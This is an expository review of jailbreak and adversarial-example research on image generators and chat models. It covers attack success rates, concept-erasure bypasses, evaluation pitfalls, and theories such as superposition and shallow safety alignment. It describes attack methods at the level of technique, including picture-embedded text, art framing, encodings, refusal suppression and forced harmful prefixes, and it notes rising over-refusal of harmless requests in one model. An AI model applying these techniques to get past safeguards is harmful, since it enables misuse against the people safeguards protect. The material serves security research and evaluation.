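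A simpler experiment suggests why this works. Xie and colleagues gave 400 harmful requests to a Gemini model that produces both text and pictures, asking once for a written answer and once for a picture containing the text. On average, the model's compliance rate was 43.8 percentage points higher when asked for a picture. Its training to refuse in writing apparently did not carry over to writing inside a picture.

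The figures from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable, since the early tests mostly covered nudity and violence. SneakyPrompt may have scored low partly because it was used on a task it was not designed for. But the best attacks on current generators still succeed most of the time.

An attacker may not need a program either. Mustafa and colleagues reworded requests by hand, for example by presenting them as art or education, and reported success rates of up to 74.47%. They tested Gemini, Qwen 2, Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4, but compared their method with program-generated attacks only on Stable Diffusion, which is old and lightly protected. In that comparison, a prompt counted as successful if any of four pictures got through. The best kind of rewording averaged 71.5%, and the best program-generated attack averaged 86.6%.

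### When no attack is needed

An image generator may also produce many harmful pictures under attack because its safeguards were weak to begin with. *PC²* (2026) describes an attack for producing politically controversial pictures, aimed mainly at the generator inside ChatGPT. Nano Banana Pro produced between 66% and 87% of the requested pictures from the unmodified prompts, depending on the category, and in one category the attack made no difference. Counting pictures that the generator would have produced anyway as successful jailbreaks would overstate the attack's effect.

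*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of weak safeguards. The researchers wrote 669 requests for pictures that would help someone do harm without necessarily looking shocking, such as forged records, fake interfaces and diagrams of dangerous procedures. They did not optimise the requests against any generator. Eleven current generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, but also produced the most harmful pictures, probably because it is better at drawing what people ask for.

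GPT Image 2 blocked every direct request in Xie and colleagues' test but hardly any in Zhu and colleagues' test. The most likely explanation is that the first set of requests was blunt, while the second described a particular document in a particular situation. Some of that framing might count as a mild jailbreak, so an attack can be hard to tell from a weak safeguard. The distinction still matters to a company, because training a model to resist computed prompts would do little to fix a product that accepts requests for forged records.

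Better filters might help more, and they would not require understanding the generator. On 500 of the harmful pictures, five existing safety classifiers each caught between 1.6% and 44%. Zhu and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 check each picture against a list of conditions, such as whether it contained the relevant content and whether it would support the harm. This method caught 90.8%, with no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures of similar kinds. They did not test it against people trying to evade it.

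### What remains after erasure

Erasure is supposed to work even when every filter fails, because the model should no longer be able to draw the concept. Pham and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, five of which change the weights and two of which only steer the drawing. They did not look for a prompt. Instead they took a few pictures of the supposedly erased concept and computed an artificial "word", a list of numbers $v$ fed in where a word's encoding would go:

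$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\big\|^2$$

This is the ordinary training loss, except that the search changes the word and keeps the model's weights fixed. Given the object's name, the seven models produced recognisable pictures of it 9.89% of the time on average. Given the artificial word, they did so 57.94% of the time. The original model did so 77.9% of the time when given the name.

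Pham and colleagues tested whether the artificial word might itself carry the missing knowledge. They trained one model on all ten handwritten digits and another with one digit left out. The method worked much worse for a digit the model had never seen. The artificial words also worked in the original, unerased model. The researchers concluded that the erasure methods mostly perform "input filtering", which cuts the link between a name and a concept that the model can still draw.

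The claim that the attack fully circumvents all seven erasure methods is too strong. After Forget-Me-Not had erased churches and springer spaniels, the attack did not bring either back in any picture. The attack also assumes that the attacker has the model's weights but cannot change them. Anyone with the weights could usually retrain the model on a few pictures of the erased concept, so the artificial word is more useful for testing erasure methods than for producing blocked content.

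Developers responded by training erased models to resist adversarial prompts. But *VisualErase* (2026) points out that these defences are still built around words or encodings associated with the concept, while newer attacks use no text at all. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, therefore tried several kinds of test on the same models. In one, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. For four of the seven erasure methods they tested, the table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object.

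| Method | Erased object, by name | Erased object, artificial word | Erased object, picture begun by original model | Unrelated objects, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x, a version of ESD | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, and STEREO trains it against adversarial prompts. Both seem to remove much more of the concept than UCE or ESD-x, but they also damage the model's ability to generate other images. Lu and colleagues distinguish models that have lost a concept from models that still have it but avoid generating it.

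### Mistaking suppression for removal

A developer who tested these four models only by naming the object would conclude that the concept was gone from all four. This problem follows fairly directly from the models' opacity. Nobody can tell from the weights whether a concept is still there, so developers have to infer it from pictures, and a model that has only been steered away from a concept produces much the same pictures as one that no longer contains it. More tests help, but passing them never proves that the concept is gone. Even with gradient ascent and STEREO, Lu and colleagues found cases where adding random noise during image generation brought back a concept that a computed prompt had failed to recover.

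Researchers have begun to examine the model's internal workings instead. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations (the numbers it computes while working) into features. They identified features that respond to a concept in the original model but respond less after erasure, then strengthened a few dozen of them in the erased model while it generated images. After erasure with ESD-x, this brought back bicycles in every test picture, cats in 74% and nudity in 71%. Strengthening random features by the same amounts brought them back in at most 6%. Monet's style never returned, and Pikachu returned in only 9% of pictures.

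These percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene. A more serious problem is that the strengthening signal comes from the original model, so the erased model may be building the concept from information the researchers supplied, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that a failure to restore Monet shows only that this particular intervention did not work. So even with complete access to the weights before and after erasure, they could not establish whether a concept was gone.

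## How often do attacks succeed on current models?

Leading models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit in Berkeley, reported that simple attacks had broken two models hundreds of times and two others not at all. However, specialists with more time and better access had already broken pre-release versions of one of the two models that resisted the simple attacks.

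### The FAR.AI leaderboard

For this comparison, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 basic jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program picked 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand.

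The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on another 24, and if it succeeded on half of those too, they ran it on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

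| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Without a jailbreak, all four models almost always refused. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times, Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one, and Claude for none.

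The attacker's skill made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so tailored attacks might do even better.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, even Grok and Gemini, probably because companies screen these requests more heavily. When the researchers sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of them before the model could respond, and Grok's blocked at least 80%. Neither service blocked any of the hacking requests this way. If filters do explain the difference, both companies could extend them to other domains.

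These costs are rough estimates. FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, assuming that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for hacking alone on Grok at $24. A stricter calculation in the full report, which includes the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably, puts it at $206. The models rank in the same order on both measures.

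By December 2026, all four models had successors, but a newer model isn't always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Stronger attackers

The zeros in the table mean only that this method found nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has jailbroken models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. One is GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI tested in mid-2026. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified.

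OpenAI had updated its safeguards after the institute discovered the flaw, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. So it is hard to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw or FAR.AI's attacks were weaker.

Much the same happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, and did not seem to make it less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated those attacks. FAR.AI tested the released model, using only chat messages and scripted follow-ups.

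Still, some models have become much harder to break. Xander Davies of the institute reported in December 2025 that it had jailbroken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that capability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models are not automatically more robust. It credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

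OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies also searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own search, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations.

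### Tests of many models

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark used in the poetry study, has tested 39 models with jailbreaks in text alone and in text with images. In MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the consortium introduced a measure called the Resilience Gap, which is the difference between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack:

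$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{attack}}$$

MLCommons reports that all 39 models scored worse under attack than they did normally. It also says that the benchmark's image portion is less developed than its text portion.

The gap measures how much a model's score drops under attack, so a less safe model can have a smaller gap. A model whose score fell from 95 to 80 would have a gap of 15, while one that fell from 50 to 45 would have a gap of only 5, even though it was much less safe both with and without the attack.

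In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of 17 benchmarks, including one on prompt injection. iAfrica reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures don't measure how easily a user could jailbreak Gemini 4. On misuse by users, the tracker's results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

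Open models generally did worse than closed ones on Gray Swan's tests. The developers of closed models may have spent more on defences, so this difference doesn't show that publishing the weights caused the weakness.

### What counts as a successful attack

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues list several ways that a language model can misjudge whether an attack worked. Many of these judges, like keyword tests, count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. An attack that fools the target may also fool the judge. If a defence filters replies with the same model that judges them, it will get a perfect score however many harmful replies that model misses. Human judges have trouble too, because most people can't tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

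FAR.AI set a fairly high standard for counting an attack as successful. Its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply for compliance, relevance to the request and how many harmful details it contained from a list prepared in advance, and the reply had to pass on all three. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

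The counts for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too low. If the judge missed that share of successes throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The judge's mistakes probably don't explain the zeros, though, because people found no successful jailbreaks in the 200 sampled replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI's criteria for its outside testers did consider quality. A jailbreak had to produce forbidden help, and OpenAI then measured how much capability the model had lost. An attack that produced harmful but useless text might not have qualified.

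A refusal rate can mislead in the other direction. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's answers to the other 17.1% were not necessarily dangerous, since SecureBio had noted of the earlier model that such answers vary in risk. A company can also raise its refusal rate by making a model more cautious about everything. Astra was more cautious with harmless requests too, allowing 95.3% of them compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

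### Adaptive attacks and repeated tries

FAR.AI used only attacks that were fixed in advance. It left out methods such as GCG, which search for an attack that works on the target model, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which one model tries to manipulate another that is working as an agent. The attacker's first message succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, but when the attacker could read the replies and change its approach over 15 rounds, it succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time.

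The results also depended on which model did the attacking. Three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of those attacks.

Fixed tests can also make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI's fixed set consists of prompts that attack programs generated specifically to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from a program it had not used in training. It also ran adaptive attacks over several turns. When an attack was allowed $n$ attempts, OpenAI counted the defence as successful only if the model withstood all $n$.

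Repeated attempts matter because even a small chance of success adds up. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per try has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. Over 100 tries the chance rises to $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, even though a developer could accurately describe the model as 98% robust.

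Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attack has a 2% success rate because it always works on one request in 50 and never on the rest. Repeating it 100 times on a request where it fails would achieve nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Measuring repeated attempts directly is therefore safer, as Gray Swan did when it tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 prompt injections. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 27.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time on Astra.

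### Why a low score cannot prove safety

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations, which limits how common they can be but doesn't rule them out. If a share $p$ of all the random combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random draws miss all of them is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. So FAR.AI can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 combinations work, and it estimates that finding one at that rate would cost $14,200.

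But with more than 100 million possible combinations, 0.3% would be about 300,000 working attacks. The estimate applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques, so it doesn't establish the minimum effort needed by an attacker who invents a new technique or chooses combinations more skillfully.

Testers who see only a model's outputs also can't tell how close it came to complying, or whether a slightly different wording would have worked. A refusal might come from a general safeguard or from a narrow filter that catches that one attack. To prove that no attack works, a tester would need an argument that covers every possible input, and refusals can't provide that, however many there are. Access to the weights wouldn't provide it either, partly because the model's internals are opaque.

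Better access seems to help testers find flaws. OpenAI let its own testers read Astra's hidden reasoning, or chain of thought, and the company's internal safeguard policies. It says this made jailbreaks easier to find. The four outside companies could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to the chain of thought of its monitoring models and to versions of its models with some guardrails removed.

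This is the developer's own account, and a proper test would run the same search with and without the access. The amount of searching also matters. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI's random search on Grok cost less than $4,000.

### Why results from different studies don't match

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of it. Both results can be right, partly because OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model alone, without the safety classifiers that protect the public product, whereas FAR.AI attacked the product as customers use it. An attack can also succeed on many requests without reaching the threshold for a universal jailbreak, 75% in any domain.

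Model rankings can be unstable even within a single study. In the experiment by Jain, Hartmann and Li, attackers succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates the researchers treated as equivalent. In one scenario, however, they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. Rankings from different scenarios agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark with a different mix of scenarios could easily have put a different model first.

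The judge's accuracy can also vary by subject. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology but 11% in hacking, so the same measured success rate could correspond to different true success rates in the two domains. MLCommons warns that an average accuracy figure can hide kinds of attack that a judge consistently misses.

Comparison is even harder when companies withhold access to their models. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so two teams testing the same product a month apart may be testing different systems, and neither can go back to check. Companies also keep some of their test results private.

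According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. MLCommons has proposed a standard classification of single-prompt jailbreaks, with documented rules for generating the attacks, which would at least let different testers run the same attacks.

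## Why do such inputs exist?

Researchers have proposed several causes. Some theories, from work on image classifiers, explain how a tiny change to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Others concern safety training and explain why a language model may still answer a harmful request that it has interpreted correctly. Opacity is not the proposed cause in any of them, though one, superposition, would explain why networks are both hard to read and easy to attack.

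### Many small changes adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on simple arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker moves every input by a small amount $\epsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score. The changes then add up, and the score rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

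where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

A colour picture 224 pixels square has $n = 150{,}528$ colour values. Suppose a logistic regression gives each value a weight of size $m = 0.001$, and an attacker can change each value by $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. One change shifts the score by only 0.00003, but if all the changes push the score in the same direction, they shift it by about 4.7, which is enough to raise the probability of a label from 9% to 91%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is $\epsilon\, m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.012, which would move a probability of 50% to about 50.3%.

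In this example, the designed change is therefore about 388 times as powerful as a random one, and the ratio grows with the size of the picture. This explains why a network can handle ordinary noise well and still fail under attack. It also suggests that training on random noise won't help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks that way, the error rate under attack was still 86% to 90%.

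Nothing about this model is hidden. Like the logistic regression that told 3s from 7s, it is completely transparent and still vulnerable.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that developers build them largely from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. If so, networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights and make similar mistakes. The researchers altered images of digits to attack a deep network, then looked at the cases that a second model also got wrong. In those cases, a simple linear classifier picked the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear. The radial basis function network also had an average confidence of just 1.2% in its mistakes under attack, compared with 97.6% for the deep network, but it generalises poorly to new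 pictures.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and behave linearly within each one. Taken literally, the theory implies that a picture and its attacked version lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random one.

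That rules out the literal version of the theory, but a weaker version could still be true, because a function made of many linear pieces can slope mostly in one direction. The success of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, suggests that networks often behave like this. However, projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, usually does better. On a truly linear model it would gain nothing, because the single step would already be the best possible attack.

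### Patterns that mean nothing to people

The arithmetic shows how small changes can add up, but not why a trained network should be sensitive to changes that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes alter patterns that are useful for classification. Training rewards a classifier for accuracy alone, so it uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it.

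They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* helps a model classify ordinary pictures but stops being reliable when someone changes the picture slightly to fool the model. The shape of a cat's ears is probably a robust feature, while a faint texture common in photographs of cats might not be.

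Their key experiment tested whether such patterns carry real information. The researchers took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class at random, say cat. They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set and trained a new classifier on the resulting pictures, whose labels would look wrong to a person. Then they tested the new classifier on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

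| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. So a classifier that had seen only dogs and other animals labelled "cat" learned to recognise real cats, and the invisible changes must have taught it how. The experiment in the last row tested whether faint traces of visible cat features in the altered pictures could explain this. Every dog picture was altered and relabelled "cat", so a classifier that relied on visible features would have learned to call dogs cats and scored badly on the test. The classifier trained on these pictures still scored far better than chance.

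In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack. The training method was unchanged, so the difference came from the data.

This theory also explains transfer, because different networks trained on similar pictures will learn the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on altered pictures made with one model. That model's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those pictures.

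*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful in general. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and patterns that help with that task might be useless for another. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, citing some constructed by another researcher that don't exploit useful patterns.

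If the theory is right, a classifier under attack is using evidence that worked in training rather than malfunctioning, and its answer looks absurd only because people judge similarity differently. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

### Too many features in too little space

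According to a third theory, such inputs exist because of how a network stores what it has learned. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature (a recognisable property, such as fur or the colour red) as a direction in the network's activations. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to represent many more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

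Superposition works only if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were often present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as each of its neighbours at strength 0.31.

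This interference gives an attacker something to exploit. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, and each direction has length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can design an input that activates many at once. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the reading of the target. This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with features in place of pixels.

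In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. But Arora et al. (2026) note in their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula for the attack does not by itself establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

Two later studies tested the link. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025), of the interpretability company Goodfire, trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They changed the amount of superposition by varying how often the features appeared, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Then they trained similar networks on adversarial examples, and superposition fell. But the amount of superposition didn't fully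 explain vulnerability, which dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Some adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their superposition would suggest.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a better-controlled experiment on small classifiers, in which they could set the number of dimensions and work out the best attack in advance. When a classifier had as many dimensions as classes, it had no superposition, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the predicted ones (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97).

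An experiment tested why attacks transfer from one network to another. When features in the training data appeared independently, each network arranged them differently, and attacks transferred only 5% of the time. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them almost identically, and the rate rose to 98%.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a classifier with ten classes. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", roughly as expected from the overlap between those classes. Across attacks, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so something other than interference in that layer must have helped them.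 Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. The linear model also shows that it isn't necessary, because that model is vulnerable despite having no hidden layer in which to pack features.

Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the primary cause, but nobody has a way to vary the amount of superposition in a real network and observe the effect. They could test only the reverse, whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Using ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They may be right, but the reduction could be a side effect of robustness. Adversarial training might teach a network to ignore brittle patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues'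 theory predicts, which would leave it fewer features to represent.

### Safety training that conflicts or falls short

A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon has misidentified the image, but in most jailbreaks written in ordinary language, the model understands the request correctly and fails by answering it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose two causes, both in how developers train the models.

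They call the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. One attack told the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless, so the model tends to obey it, and in ordinary text refusals rarely come after such phrases. GPT-4 then complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% when asked directly. With a neutral greeting in place of the phrase, the rate was 6%. Another attack, which forbade the usual wording of refusals, succeeded 25% of the time, and reversing its rules cut this to zero. These controls show that the attacks depended on what the instructions said, not just on the extra text in the prompt.

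The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns its general abilities from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it has abilities that safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues sent requests in a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them. Two years later, Bisconti and colleagues suggested that the smallest GPT-5 model resisted requests written as poems for much the same reason.

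Attacks that combined several techniques did best, and the top one succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Safety training can be narrow. Claude 1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also tests combined attacks, using techniques that a model resists individually, to move further from what its safety training covered.

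Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. The conflict comes from the training objective, which typically penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. A more capable model also has more abilities for safety training to cover. Davies later found that capability explains little of the difference in resistance between models, which fits this prediction fairly well.

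The two categories are so broad that almost any successful jailbreak can be classified after the fact as either a conflict between helpfulness and safety or something that safety training missed. They are most convincing when they predict which attacks will work, as in the experiments with controls. Wei and colleagues could confirm their ideas only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the models and their training private. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

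### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A more specific theory is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer 500 times less likely just by making its first token 500 times less likely. The model then seems safe in ordinary use, but if an attacker gets it to produce that first token, the rest of the answer is almost as likely as it was before training.

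In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the open models Llama 2 and Gemma before and after safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions of each model differed most in their predictions for the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal. Training on ordinary text had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training had only to supply the beginning.

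In the reverse test, the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and the safety-trained Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. This explains why GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin by agreeing, and why Liu and colleagues found that most of the difficulty lay in the first word.

Qi and colleagues provided the best evidence that this shallowness causes vulnerability by reducing it. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, using examples in which up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. This taught the model to stop partway. The five-token attack then succeeded only 2.8% of the time, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, with little loss of usefulness. GCG still sometimes worked, so shallow training can't be the only weakness it exploits.

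Safety training may affect mainly the opening of a response because it doesn't teach models to recover from a harmful start. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach recovery either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never practises it.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In standard training, the correction to the score of the right next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. A surprising token with $p=0.1$ therefore gets a correction 90 times as large as one with $p=0.99$. Once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that later tokens are nearly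 certain, but their average probability in the models they measured was only around 0.5, so the real effect must be weaker. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues instead that early tokens receive more of the training signal because they affect every later prediction.

Lyu and colleagues also argue that training should aim for recovery at any point in a reply, rather than for depth. When they inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal that was already well under way, the model often continued from the harmful passage. This attack requires control over the model's own output, which someone typing into a chatbot doesn't normally have.

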